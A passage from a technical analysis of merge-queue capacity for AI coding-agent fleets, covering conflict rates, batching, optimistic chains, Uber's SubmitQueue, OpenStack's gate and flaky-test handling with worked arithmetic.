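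Scheduling can also keep agents apart, but the work takes longer. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this on the histories of 97 repositories. Delaying tasks that a model predicted would share files with work in progress removed a median of 92% of the overlaps, but the work took 65% longer. With perfect knowledge of which tasks would overlap, it would have taken 33% longer. Running one task at a time took 167% longer.

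### Collisions in the example repository

If each change in the example repository is pending for one test run, Little's law gives 50 × 0.5 = 25 pending changes. If every change could affect every other, the newest would have a 56–71% chance of a real conflict.

Suppose the build graph shows twelve independent areas with equal traffic, and two changes in the same area have a 3–5% chance of conflicting. Changes arrive at random, so the number pending in each area varies, but on average 2 of the 24 other pending changes are in the same area as the newest one. That gives the newest change a 6.5–9.5% chance of a conflict. At 1,200 changes a day, this comes to roughly 80 to 115 real conflicts, more than the 60 changes that are faulty on their own.

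Conflicts are more likely when traffic is uneven. If half of all changes go to one of the twelve areas, about twelve other changes are pending there when a new one arrives, and the new change's chance of a conflict is between a third and nearly a half. The effect of uneven traffic can be summarized by the chance that two random changes land in the same area, which is the sum of the squares of each area's share of the traffic. With equal shares, it is 1/12, or 8%. With half the traffic in one area and the rest spread evenly over the other eleven, it is 27%, slightly higher than the 25% for a repository with four equally busy areas.

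Delay can cancel the benefit of dividing the codebase into areas. A six-hour wait would leave 300 changes open, 25 in each area, and the newest change in an area would again have a 56–71% chance of a conflict.

These figures leave out changes that merge while an agent is still writing. In two hours, up to 100 changes could reach the main branch, about eight of them in the agent's own area. If the agent never updates its copy, the formula gives a 24–34% chance that its change conflicts with one of them. Updating the copy and rerunning the tests just before submission would expose most of these conflicts while the agent can still fix them. The queue would then mainly have to handle changes that are still pending.

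A team with a merge queue can estimate its own *p* instead of using Uber's. For each submission, the team needs to record how many changes in the same area were ahead of it, and whether it passed alone but failed when combined with them. Rerunning both tests guards against random failures. Plotting the failure rate against the number of changes ahead gives a curve like Uber's, and comparing that curve with the formula will show whether a few risky kinds of change cause most of the conflicts.

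## Choosing a merge queue and working out its capacity

A merge queue has to test each change on top of the changes that will merge before it. In the example repository, a test run takes 30 minutes and 50 changes arrive every hour. A queue's capacity therefore depends on how many changes it can merge or reject during one run.

Let *f* be the chance that a change fails in the queue. The estimates start with the 5% of changes that are faulty on their own, then add real conflicts. Tests that fail at random raise *f* further, and the next section covers them. As before, a queue can serve two agents for every change it handles per hour, and the 80% allowance is applied at the end.

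### One change at a time

The simplest queue combines the first approved change with the latest main branch, runs the tests, merges the change if they pass, and moves on to the next. The Rust programming language project works this way, using a bot called bors. According to rustc-dev-guide's *Testing with CI*, a manual for people who work on the Rust compiler, a full run takes about two hours and bors runs only one at a time. Nobody may merge by hand, so the main branch can't change during a run and bors merges exactly the code it tested.

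The queue could finish 12 two-hour runs a day, and the manual gives a practical maximum of about ten merges. One agent working at the example's pace submits 12 changes a day, so it could fill Rust's queue alone. Failed runs lower the limit further. *Rust-lang CI issues*, an undated list of problems with the project's testing, gives a success rate of barely above 50% for these runs.

Rust merges more changes per test run by grouping them. A team member picks several pending changes they judge to be safe, such as typo fixes, and combines them into one pull request called a rollup, which bors tests once. Turon (2018) complained that rollups tended to fail on their first few tries and blocked the queue meanwhile. They also jumped ahead of harder changes, whose authors then had to update their work.

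The project has kept the one-at-a-time rule while improving the software that applies it. The Rust Blog's *Infrastructure Team 2025 Q4 Recap and Q1 2026 Plan* (2026) reports that a rewritten bors now merges all changes to the main Rust repository. By July the team had also sped up bors's check that a pull request can still merge, from 30 minutes to one minute, according to the Rust Blog's *Infrastructure Team 2026 Q2 Recap and Q3 Plan* (2026). That check is separate from the two-hour test run.

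In the example repository, as calculated earlier, one at a time means two changes an hour, or four agents.

### Batches

A batching queue does for every change what Rust's team does by hand for the safe ones. It combines *b* changes, tests them once, and merges them all if the run passes. All *b* changes are sound with probability (1 − *f*)ᵇ, so the average number merged per run is

b × (1 − f)ᵇ.

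At *f* = 5%, the average number of changes merged per run peaks at 7.2, with a batch of about 20 that passes 36% of the time. That is about 14 changes an hour, enough for 28 agents. Larger batches merge fewer changes on average because they fail more often.

The formula counts a failed batch as one lost run, but the queue still has to find the faulty change. The usual method is bisection: split the batch in half, test each half, and split again any half that fails. Each split adds two runs. At *f* = 5%, a batch of 16 takes 6.5 runs on average and merges about 15 changes.

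| Changes per batch | Chance that the batch passes | Merged an hour, search not counted | Merged an hour, with bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 90% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 81% | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 66% | 10.6 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 44% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| 32 | 19% | 12.4 | 4.5 |

With the search included, batches of eight do best, but they support only about ten agents. Testing both halves at the same time would be faster, but if both pass, nobody has yet tested them together.

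Batching works much better when failures are rare. At *f* = 1%, batches of 16 would merge about 14 changes an hour even with bisection. *Merge fast or merge cheap* (Draward, 2025) simulated a queue where only one change in a thousand had a real conflict. Raising the batch size from 1 to 16 cut machine time per change from about 41 minutes to 9, while the average time to merge rose from 42 minutes to 65, partly because changes waited for a batch to fill. Draward works for Trunk, which sells a merge queue. The simulated conflict rate is also far below the 5% that Uber measured for just two related changes.

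In 2019, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described how Chromium, the open-source browser project, collected changes every few hours and tested them together for about four hours. If the run failed, the system rejected the whole batch, people looked for the faulty change by hand, and the sound changes had to wait for another round. Batching also guarantees only that the code works after the whole batch is applied. A version partway through a batch may be broken, which matters to anyone who later wants to return to it.

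### Optimistic chains

An optimistic queue tests all waiting changes at the same time, each combined with all the changes ahead of it, on the assumption that those will pass. This is the simplest form of speculative testing, in which a change's tests start before the results for the changes ahead are known. The open-source test system Zuul, GitHub's merge queue and GitLab's merge trains all work this way.

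Because a failure restarts every run behind it, each round of testing gives a final result for every change up to and including the first failure. If changes fail independently at rate *f*, the first failure comes on average at position 1/*f*. At a 5% failure rate, that is 20 changes per round, or 40 an hour, enough for 80 agents.

Runs far behind the first failure are mostly wasted. With 50 changes waiting, the queue would start 50 runs but use only about 20 of the results.

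Real conflicts shorten the chain, and they do more damage the longer it gets, because each change can conflict with everything ahead of it. If *p* is the chance that two changes in the same area conflict, the first *k* changes all pass with probability

(1 − f)ᵏ × (1 − p)^(k(k − 1)/2).

The average position of the first failure is the sum of these probabilities for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the whole repository is treated as one area and *p* is between 3.3% and 5%, the range from Uber's data, the first failure comes on average at about the sixth change. The chain then handles 11 to 13 changes an hour, enough for 22 to 26 agents.

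If the repository has twelve equally busy independent areas, two random changes share an area one time in twelve, so *p*/12 replaces *p* in the formula. A single chain for the whole repository then settles 12 or 13 changes per run, which supports about 50 agents. GitHub's and GitLab's queues ignore the build graph and use a single chain like this.

A queue's guarantee also depends on merging the same code that it tested. On 23 April 2026, a defect in GitHub's merge queue broke this guarantee for groups of several pull requests merged by squashing, which condenses each request into a single commit. The resulting commits undid work that had merged earlier. GitHub counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. Git still held all the original commits, but the main branches were wrong, and GitHub couldn't safely repair every repository automatically. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*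 reports that customers, including Modal and Zipline, had to go through their histories by hand, revert the bad commits and reapply the lost ones. GitHub said that month that it was optimising the queue for repositories that receive thousands of pull requests a day.

### Uber's speculation tree

An optimistic queue tests each change on the assumption that every change ahead of it will merge. Uber's SubmitQueue also accounts for the other possible outcomes. Suppose changes 1, 2 and 3 arrive in that order and might all conflict with one another. Change 1 needs one run. Change 2 has two possible runs, one with change 1 and one without, depending on whether change 1 merges. Change 3 has four possible runs. These seven runs form a tree, and the queue will end up using exactly three of them.

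Running the whole tree would guarantee an answer for every change in the time of one run, but the number of runs is 2ⁿ − 1 for *n* changes, which is 1,023 for ten. SubmitQueue instead estimates the chance that it will need each run and starts with the likeliest. The run with changes 1 and 2 is useful only if change 1 passes, so the chance of needing it equals change 1's chance of passing. For the run with all three changes, the formula is

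P(needed) = P(1 passes) × [P(2 passes) − P(1 and 2 conflict)].

The term in brackets is the chance that change 2 passes on top of change 1. For that to happen, change 2 must pass on its own and not conflict with change 1. Suppose each change has a 95% chance of passing alone and each pair has a 5% chance of conflicting.

| Changes in the run | When the queue needs the result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
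| 1 | Always | 100% |
| 1, 2 | 1 merges | 95% |
| 2 | 1 fails | 5% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 and 2 merge | 85.5% |
| 1, 3 | 1 merges, 2 fails | 9.5% |
| 2, 3 | 1 fails, 2 merges | 4.75% |
| 3 | 1 and 2 fail | 0.25% |

With three machines, the best choice here is the same as in an optimistic chain. The choices differ when a change is likely to fail. If change 1 had only a 30% chance of passing, the run with change 2 alone would have a 70% chance of being useful, against 30% for the run with changes 1 and 2. SubmitQueue would leave change 1 out of the runs behind it, while an optimistic queue would include it and probably have to restart those runs.

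The estimates come from a statistical model that Uber trained on past changes. Its most useful signals included how many earlier speculative runs had succeeded for the change and whether the change had passed its tests before submission. Failed speculative runs and repeated attempts to merge lowered the estimate. The model updates its estimates as runs finish. When the engineers tried fixed probabilities instead, the queue chose worse runs and changes waited longer.

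Ananthanarayanan and colleagues report that the model is 97% accurate, which is hard to judge without knowing what share of changes pass. If 95% do, a model that always predicts success is 95% accurate. The name of a change's author was a strong predictor at Uber, but it would probably help less in a fleet where the same agent writes most of the changes.

SubmitQueue combines this model with the conflict detection from the previous section. Independent changes don't appear in each other's trees and can merge in parallel. If change 1 may conflict with both 2 and 3, but 2 and 3 are independent of each other, the tree shrinks from seven runs to five. The queue also skips build steps that an earlier run in the tree has already done.

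### The replay against a perfect predictor

Uber's engineers tested these designs by replaying changes to the company's iOS repository from the first nine months of 2018. They sent the changes into each queue at fixed rates from 100 to 500 an hour, with 100 to 500 machines. As a benchmark they built an "oracle", a version of the queue that is given the result of every run in advance and so never wastes one. The table shows each design's median time to settle a change at 500 changes an hour, as a multiple of the oracle's.

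| Design | 100 machines | 500 machines |
|---|---|---|
| SubmitQueue | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Optimistic chain | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Every run in the tree, with no prediction | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| One at a time, with independent changes in parallel | about 80 | about 80 |

SubmitQueue's median turnaround time was at worst 3.0 times the oracle's, when 200 changes arrived an hour with 100 machines. A queue that tested changes one at a time merged 95% fewer changes per hour than the oracle. SubmitQueue merged up to 60% fewer than the oracle when machines were scarce and about 20% fewer with 500 machines.

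Giving the optimistic chain five times as many machines did not raise its throughput. Throughput depends on how many changes in a row pass before one fails, and in Uber's data that number was always below 100. A hundred machines could already test every change up to the first failure. Any extra machines tested changes behind it, and the queue discarded those results. Only fewer failures or faster tests can raise this limit, which the 1/*f* formula describes.

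SubmitQueue can use extra machines because it can prepare for failures. In a chain of 20 changes, preparing for any single failure takes 190 runs on top of the original 20, because each possible failure requires a spare run for every change behind it. If a predictor can pick out the two or three doubtful changes, SubmitQueue needs only a fraction of those spare runs.

Conflict detection also cut the 95th-percentile time (within which 95% of changes were settled) by up to 60% for the oracle, substantially for SubmitQueue, and by only 20% for the optimistic chain.

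The replay is the best public evidence on queues at agent-like rates, since 500 changes an hour is ten times the example repository's traffic. But people, not agents, wrote those changes, and Uber's engineers were testing their own system. Uber's experience in production supports the result. In one week before SubmitQueue's launch, the iOS main branch was green only 52% of the time, and the engineers say it stayed green after the launch.

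### Letting small changes overtake large ones

The 2019 version of SubmitQueue merged or rejected conflicting changes strictly in order of arrival. Large changes were slow to test and could conflict with nearly every change behind them, so small changes waited even after their own tests had finished. Uber says some waited as long as two hours. For a time, the company made engineers merge large changes outside US business hours.

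In May 2023, Uber's Go code repository began letting small changes merge ahead of large ones. If a small change B arrives while a large change A is still being tested, the queue tests B both on the main branch alone and on top of A. If both runs pass, B can merge without waiting for A. If A then fails, the main branch contains only B, which the queue has tested. If A passes, the branch contains both changes, and every affected part of the combined code has already passed in one of the runs, because merging the changes in either order gives the same code. If both of B's runs fail, the queue can reject B immediately. This reasoning assumes that identical code always gives identical test results, which is untrue when tests fail randomly.

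The 95th-percentile wait in the Go repository was 74% lower in June 2023 than in April. The drawback is that change B has to pass every run in its part of the tree, and the number of those runs doubles with each conflicting change ahead of it.

Uber's 2024 redesign reduced the number of runs by predicting how long each would take. In an example from Juloori and colleagues, a large change that needs about 35 minutes arrives at 10:00, and a small one that needs about 15 arrives a minute later. Allowing for uncertainty in both estimates, the small change has a 99.8% chance of finishing first, so the queue tests it both with and without the large change. If the small change were likely to finish later, it couldn't overtake the large one, and the queue would test only the most likely outcome. The redesign also sets a minimum probability below which the queue won't start a run. Before the redesign,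 the queue cancelled an estimated 40–65% of its runs before they finished.

Uber switched to the new method in its three largest repositories on 22 July 2024 and compared the weeks before and after.

| Repository | Runs per change, before | Runs per change, after | 95th-percentile wait, before | 95th-percentile wait, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 3.4 | 1.9 | 34 minutes | 19 minutes |
| iOS | 4.9 | 2.6 | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
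| Android | 5.4 | 2.0 | 25 minutes | 17 minutes |

Weekly processor time also fell, by 35% to 52%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in traffic could explain some of the drop, but runs per change fell sharply in all three repositories right after the switch.

### A queue for the example repository

Separating the areas changes the example's capacity the most. The table includes real conflicts, using Uber's range for *p*, and assumes the team has enough machines.

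| Design | Changes an hour | Agents at full capacity | Agents at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Batches of eight, with bisection, conflicts not counted | about 5 | about 10 | about 8 |
| One optimistic chain for the whole repository | 24–27 | 48–53 | 39–43 |
| Twelve areas, one at a time in each | 24 | 48 | 38 |
| Twelve areas, with a chain in each | 134–154 | 270–310 | 210–250 |
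| The same, with half the traffic in one area | 22–26 | 45–51 | 36–41 |

Only separate chains with evenly spread traffic can serve all 100 agents. If half the changes go to one area, 25 an hour arrive there, and its chain can handle only 11 to 13. Halving the test run to 15 minutes would raise that to 22 to 26, which barely matches the traffic. Splitting the busy area in two would help more, since it also removes the conflicts between the halves. Changes that affect several areas would lower all the figures for separate areas, because they wait in more than one chain.

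Prediction is the other way to raise a busy area's limit, but a team needs a long record of past changes to train a model like Uber's. For a team that already has a build graph, separate chains are the simpler first step.

### Whether queues can keep up with agents

Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, told Lenny's Podcast in 2025 that agents were producing so many more pull requests that the merge queue quickly became a bottleneck and the company had to "completely re-architect it". He estimated that Claude Code was generating more than half of the company's pull requests, probably over 70%. The interview doesn't cover how the new queue works or how many changes it handles.

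Mitchell Hashimoto, a founder of the infrastructure company HashiCorp, doubts that merge queues can keep up. In *Mitchell Hashimoto’s new way of writing code*, a February 2026 episode of The Pragmatic Engineer podcast, he said that merge queues work for people "at a certain scale" but can get deep. He called ten times the load a conservative guess, and thinks that at 100 or 1,000 times it becomes "completely untenable" to get changes onto a coherent main branch quickly. These multiples are hypothetical, but he also said that the companies using agents most heavily were already struggling to manage their merge queues. He advises an unnamed startup working on the problem.

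The most detailed reply comes from Julien Danjou, who has the opposite interest because he runs Mergify, which sells merge queues. He says so in both of his replies. In *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*, he agrees that a queue that handles one change at a time will fail under agents, but argues that speculation, batching and bisection can replace it. In *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. AI Agents Need More* (2026), written for Mergify's site, he adds separate lanes for independent parts of the repository and a light round of tests before the heavy one. He mistakenly names Uber's SubmitQueue as an example of batching with bisection, though both of Uber's papers list batching as future work.

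Uber's data supports Danjou up to a point. The example fleet's 1,200 changes a day come to about 36,000 a month. Juloori and colleagues report that SubmitQueue handles tens of thousands a month for more than 4,000 engineers, though across six repositories. At ten times the example's traffic, or 500 changes an hour, even twelve separate chains would fall far short, but SubmitQueue came within about 30% of the oracle's median time at that rate in the replay. Nobody has published a test at 5,000 an hour. If Hashimoto means the queues most teams use now, the arithmetic supports his claim at ten times the load, but no data supports it for every possible queue.

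Danjou's own blog discusses the cost of the better designs more candidly than the company's does. He argues that the real limit becomes whether a team can afford to run its tests hundreds of times a day, and that few teams have Google's machines or budget. With one run per change, the example repository's 25 pending changes would keep 25 test runs in progress. At the 1.9 to 2.6 runs per change that Uber reached after its redesign, roughly 45 to 65 runs would be in progress, and at the 3.4 to 5.4 it had before, 85 to 135. Ten times the traffic would multiply all of these numbers by ten.

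## Allowing for tests that fail at random

The queue capacities so far assume that a test run fails only when something is wrong with the code. But some tests are flaky, meaning they can pass or fail on identical code. A queue has to rerun a test to distinguish a random failure from a real one. Flaky tests therefore raise *f*, the chance that a change fails in the queue, even when the changes are no worse.

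### Why tests flake

Most flaky tests depend on something they don't control. For example, a database may return rows in any order unless the query specifies one, so a test that expects a fixed order will sometimes fail. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes, including threads that race each other, random data without a fixed seed, careless use of the system clock and time limits that are too tight. Some tests also change something that can make the next run fail, such as a counter that they raise and don't reset.

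Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, also attributes flakiness to unreliable third-party code and infrastructure faults. In 2017 Google found that larger tests, measured by program size, memory use or the number of libraries needed, were more likely to flake.

Some random failures come from the tools that run the tests. Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) compares real tests with the simplest possible test in the same framework. For unit tests, which check a small piece of code in isolation, the simplest test failed at random well under 1% of the time. In some frameworks for end-to-end tests, which exercise a whole product, it failed up to 10% of the time. Rewriting a test can't make it more reliable than the simplest test in its framework.

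### From one test to a whole run

Suppose a run contains *n* tests, and each fails at random with chance *q*, independently of the others. All of them pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one random failure is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If the example repository runs 10,000 tests on each change and *q* is 1 in 100,000, the chance that a change hits at least one random failure is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or 9.5%. A developer who submits two changes a day would hit a random failure about once a week and lose half an hour to the rerun. The example fleet submits 1,200 changes a day, so about 114 of them would fail at random, nearly twice the 60 that are faulty.

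In an optimistic queue, each of those failures also restarts the runs behind it. A change passes only if it is sound (95%) and its run has no random failure (90.5%), so 0.95 × 0.905 = 86% of changes pass and *f* rises to 14%. The queue settles 1/*f* changes per run on average, which is now about 7 instead of 20, or 14 an hour instead of 40. Its capacity falls from 80 agents to about 28.

The estimate of 28 agents is still slightly too high. About 9% of submissions are sound changes that the queue rejects because a test fails at random, and their authors will submit them again. This raises *v*, the number of passes per change, to 1.1 and lowers the estimate to 26 agents.

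| Chance that one test fails at random | Runs with a random failure | *f* | Changes settled an hour | Agents | Agents, with resubmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 6% | 34 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 14% | 14 | 28 | 26 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 65% | 3 | 6 | 2 |

These figures, like the original 80, leave out real conflicts. Including conflicts lowers the throughput of the design with a separate chain for each of twelve equal areas from 134–154 changes an hour to about 102–111. That is still enough for about 150 to 160 agents after resubmissions and the 80% allowance. If each chain needs to run only its own twelfth of the tests, the chance of a random failure drops to 0.8% and most of the loss disappears.

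### Published flake rates

Google has published the most figures. Memon and colleagues counted 5.56 million test targets, each containing one or more tests, in a month of Google's data from early 2016. Of these, 115,160 both passed and failed during the month, and 46,694 of those (41%) were flaky.

Micco reports that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. In tests run after merges, 84% of switches from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Google kept fixing flaky tests, but new ones appeared about as fast.

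Other figures look much lower, mostly because they are shares of something else. In 2017 Google counted about 63,000 tests with a flaky run in one week, under 2% of the total. Ziftci and Cavalcanti, who worked at Google, reported in 2020 that 4.56% of Google's test failures were flaky, and gave an estimated 5% for Microsoft's Windows and Dynamics products. Berndt and colleagues cite a Google figure of 3.5% for the share of CI runs that fail because of flakes. Atlassian's *Taming Test Flakiness* mixes up the denominators, giving Google's 16% as a share of test failures when Micco's figure is a share of tests.

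Atlassian reports that flaky tests caused up to 21% of main-branch build failures in the repository for the user interface of Jira, its project-tracking product, and about 15% of build failures in the repository for Jira's server code. It estimates that the resulting reruns take more than 150,000 developer hours a year.

GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020) is the closest match to the example. In GitHub's main codebase, about 9% of commits (1 in 11) had at least one build fail because of a flaky test. A system for managing flaky tests cut that rate 18-fold, to about 0.5%.

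A team can measure its own rate by rerunning every failed queue run on unchanged code and counting how many pass. A very low rate for a single test is much harder to measure, because at 1,200 runs a day, a test with a *q* of 1 in 100,000 would fail at random only about once every 83 days.

### How OpenStack's gate seized up

Developers from many companies build OpenStack, which is open-source software for running cloud data centres. They call their merge queue the gate, and Zuul runs it as an optimistic chain.

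In November 2013 the gate nearly stopped. On the 20th, Boylan (2013) reported in *The recent gate performance and how it affects you* that the queue held 130 changes and that the one at the front had been approved 18 hours earlier. The maintainers emptied the queue, asked developers to hold back anything but critical fixes, and put possible fixes for the flaky failures at the front. Gordon (2013) reported in *Unwedging the gate* that the queue had reached 145 changes and that clearing the blockage still took 26 hours. In that time, the failure rate in the tests that run before a change enters the gate fell from about 87% to below 10%.

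At a failure rate of 87%, the 1/*f* formula gives 1.15 changes per round, hardly better than testing one at a time. The gate's failure rate was lower, but Gordon's worst case was also about one change an hour.

Gordon traced the collapse to just two new intermittent bugs on top of several old ones, and quotes a colleague, Jeremy Stanley, as saying that "nondeterministic failures breed more nondeterministic failures". Developers were so used to random failures that they resubmitted changes until they passed, including changes that had introduced a flaky fault. One change that added a troublesome test went through the gate four times before it merged.

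In January 2014 the gate again slowed almost to a halt. On Sunday the 19th it merged four changes in 24 hours, Dague reported in *Changes coming in gate structure* (2014). Three days later, Dague wrote in *Gate Update* (2014) that 107 changes were queued, that the one at the front had been waiting 45 hours, and that 58 merges in a day was the best in some time.

Dague blamed part of the trouble on developers who submitted changes that could not pass the gate. The project therefore began to require a recent clean test run before a change could enter the gate, a rule it calls "clean check". In *How to reduce number of rechecks* (2021), maintainers wrote that they had traced some intermittent bugs to developers who kept rerunning tests until they passed.

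### Zuul's adjustable window

The other response was to limit how much of the queue Zuul tests at once. Zuul's *Project Gating* describes a window at the front of the queue. Changes outside it wait and use no machines. The window starts at 20 changes, grows by one with each merge and halves with each failure, down to a minimum size. Zuul's designers took the idea from TCP, the internet protocol that slows a sender down when the network drops data.

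The window finds a sensible size without anyone measuring *f*. It neither grows nor shrinks on average when the gain from merges equals the loss from failures, (1 − f) × 1 = f × W/2, which gives

W = 2(1 − f)/f.

At a failure rate of 5%, the window stays around 38 changes, and at 14% around 12. Both are a little under twice the average distance to the first failure. With 50 changes waiting at a 14% failure rate, Zuul would test about 12 at a time instead of 50 and still settle about six per round, compared with seven if it tested them all. The window reduces the number of machines needed, but it can't raise the limit of 1/*f* changes settled per round. Projects can tune the window, and OpenStack has used a minimum of 10 changes and growth of two per merge.

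Zuul also keeps a failed change in the queue until everything ahead of it has passed, as Stanley explained in an exchange with Benton (2014). If something ahead fails, Zuul tests the change again, so authors don't lose their place in the queue because of a fault in someone else's change.

*Gate Status* (Dague, 2014) credited the window on 24 January 2014 with reducing wasted restarts. By the 27th the queue was down to nine changes, after more than 100 merges on both Friday and Saturday. But OpenStack had also added machines and fixed several bugs that week, and traffic is lower on weekends, so the improvement can't be attributed to the window alone.

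### What each remedy costs and hides

A queue can rerun a failed test before rejecting the change. With the example's *q* of 1 in 100,000, a test would fail at random twice in a row once in ten billion tries, so one rerun would bring the capacity back from 28 agents to almost 80.

Retries help less in real test suites, because a minority of tests causes most of the flakiness. Google lets developers mark a test as flaky, and it then counts as failed only after three failures in a row. Under that rule, a suite of 10,000 tests with Google's average flake rate of 1.5% would fail at random in about 3% of runs if all the tests were equally flaky. If 16% of the tests had all the flakiness, each of those would fail on 9.4% of attempts, and about 73% of runs would still fail at random.

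Reruns also take time and machines. In Micco's example, a 15-minute test needs 45 minutes to report a real break under the three-failure rule. In a later talk, *Advances in Continuous Integration Testing @Google*, Micco put reruns at 2% to 16% of Google's testing compute.

Real faults can be intermittent too, and a rule that requires three failures in a row can miss them. If a fault breaks a test half the time, one run has a 50% chance of catching it, while the three-failure rule has a 12.5% chance. If the fault breaks the test only 10% of the time, the rule's chance falls to 0.1%.

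A team can quarantine a flaky test by taking it out of the set that blocks merging, then ask its owner to fix it. One test that fails 1% of the time causes as many random failures as 1,000 tests that fail at the example's rate, so removing a few of the worst can help a lot. Atlassian says its system recovered more than 22,000 builds in a quarter and identified 7,000 flaky tests. The system keeps running quarantined tests elsewhere and restores those that stay healthy.

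*Athena* (Shah, 2019) describes a similar system at Dropbox, which runs its slowest and flakiest end-to-end tests only after merging. Those tests are still useful. *SafeRevert* reports that Google's engineers can trace a break to the change that caused it even when the test is flaky.

Until the owner fixes a quarantined test, though, it no longer blocks changes that break the code it covers. Micco warns that quarantine "could easily mask a real race condition". When a reader asked how often flaky tests pointed to real bugs, Google (2016) answered that it kept no accurate count.

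Deleting a test that fails at random takes almost no effort, but it permanently removes the protection the test gave. Blair (2014), in *Thoughts on the patch test failure rate and moving forward*, concluded that most of OpenStack's seemingly random failures came from real bugs in OpenStack, many of them old, which better tests had only recently exposed. Deleting those tests would have made the gate faster but left the bugs in place. The project did skip one such test in November 2013 as a stopgap.

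**Estimating each test's flake rate.** Facebook, since renamed Meta, treats every test as flaky to some degree and asks how flaky. Its model has two unknowns for each test: the chance *b* that the code or the services it relies on are really broken, and the chance *q* that the test fails when they are fine. With one retry allowed, the possible results have these probabilities:

| Result | Probability |
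|---|---|
| Passes at once | (1 − b)(1 − q) |
| Fails, then passes | (1 − b) × q × (1 − q) |
| Fails twice | b + (1 − b) × q² |

We can then estimate both unknowns by counting each result in a test's recent history. If a test eventually passed on 1,000 versions of the code and failed at first on 50 of them, *q* is about 5%. Facebook makes these estimates with Bayesian statistics, which also show how uncertain they are. The calculation takes a fraction of a second and needs no extra test runs, because it uses results that CI already produces.

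Estimating how often each test fails at random helps a team decide which tests to rerun, quarantine or repair, but it doesn't speed up the queue by itself. Facebook opens a ticket when a test becomes less reliable and stops using the test to check changes if its owner doesn't fix it in time. Someone still has to investigate the cause, because a high estimate can come from either a badly written test or an intermittent bug in the product.

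For the example repository, automatically rerunning failed tests and quarantining those that fail at random most often would probably recover most of the lost capacity. But the team should also log every failure that goes away on a rerun, because otherwise it has no way to notice an intermittent bug getting worse.

### Agents that write and repair flaky tests

Agents affect both *n* and *q*. If 1,000 changes merged each day and each added one test, the example's suite would double in ten days. With the same *q*, the share of runs with a random failure would rise from 9.5% to 18%.

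Agents may also write flakier tests than people do. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used a program to look for risky patterns in tests from open-source projects, and it flagged agents' tests about 45% more often than people's. Agents relied more often on unpredictable values (5.2% against 3.1%) and on files (4.4% against 3.5%), though slightly less often on waiting for background work. These figures indicate risk rather than a measured flake rate, because a flagged test isn't necessarily flaky.

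Berndt and colleagues asked two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, to extend the test suites of four database systems, and ran each test 30 times. In SAP HANA, 0.07% of the existing tests were flaky, compared with 0.29% and 0.39% of the passing tests that the two models added. In MySQL, the existing rate was 0.61% and the models' rates were 0.18% and 0.71%. DuckDB and SQLite had no flaky tests before, but the models added 99 among the hundreds of thousands they generated. Of the 115 flaky tests across all four systems, 72 depended on an order that the database doesn't guarantee.

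Thirty runs will almost always expose a test that fails 15% of the time, but they have only about a one-in-four chance of exposing one that fails 1% of the time. The true rates are therefore probably higher for both old and new tests. Newer models may also do better.

Models also copy flakiness from example tests. When the researchers added a check that failed on a coin flip to the existing tests, the models reproduced it in two thirds of the new SAP HANA tests and half of the new MySQL ones. The researchers advise fixing flaky tests before asking a model to write more.

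Repairing flaky tests is a more promising use of agents. In June 2026 Atlassian described agents that do this for its Jira engineers, who had been running into about one flaky test a day and spending two hours on each. An agent runs the failing test repeatedly, sometimes on a deliberately slowed processor to imitate a busy test machine. If it can reproduce the failure, it proposes a fix, which an engineer reviews. Atlassian says this cut engineers' time on flaky tests by up to 80%, or about a week of work a month. It sells the tools involved and doesn't say how many proposed fixes engineers rejected. Atlassian has since added a button to Bitbucket, its code-hosting service, that starts a similar repair.

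Random failures can also mislead an agent that is working on something else. If the agent in the example runs all 10,000 tests on a correct change, it has a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure unrelated to its work. If it then edits the code, the next run will pass 90.5% of the time even if the edit did nothing, and the agent will seem to have fixed a bug. Requiring agents to rerun a failed test on unchanged code before editing anything would prevent most of these false repairs and would take a few minutes per failure.

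## Deciding which tests run before merging and which after

The merge-queue capacities above assume that the team has enough machines to test every change. The total machine time needed is the number of changes, times the test runs per change, times the machine time per run. Each run takes more machine time as the number of tests grows, and a growing fleet of agents adds both changes and tests.

Suppose one run of the example repository's 10,000 tests takes 20 machine-hours, or about seven seconds a test. Finishing it in 30 minutes takes 40 machines in parallel. With two runs per change, roughly what Uber's queue has needed since its redesign, 50 changes an hour use 50 × 2 × 20 = 2,000 machine-hours every hour. That keeps 2,000 machines constantly busy, not counting the tests that agents run in their own copies.

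If the agents and the tests both double, the same calculation gives 100 × 2 × 40 = 8,000 machines, so twice the agents need four times the machines. If the number of agents stays at 100 but the suite gains 1,000 tests of average length a day, as supposed earlier, they will need 4,000 machines after ten days and 8,000 after thirty.

### How Google stopped testing every change

Before 2009, according to Kondareddy and colleagues, each Google team ran its own test system, possibly on machines under people's desks. Google then launched a central one, the Test Automation Platform (TAP). Teams only had to list the code they wanted tested and where to send failure notices, and TAP replaced the older systems within a few years. For each change, it ran every test that the change could affect according to the build graph. By 2012 Google was running low on machines for it.

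Memon and colleagues explain that the number of changes and the number of tests were each growing at a roughly steady rate, so the computing needed grew quadratically. Google therefore stopped running all the affected tests on each change after it merged. TAP now waits until machines are free, picks a recent version of the main branch, and runs every test that any change since the last batch could have affected. If five of those changes affect the same test, it runs once instead of five times. The computing needed then depends mainly on the number of tests and how often a batch starts, and much less on how many changes arrive.

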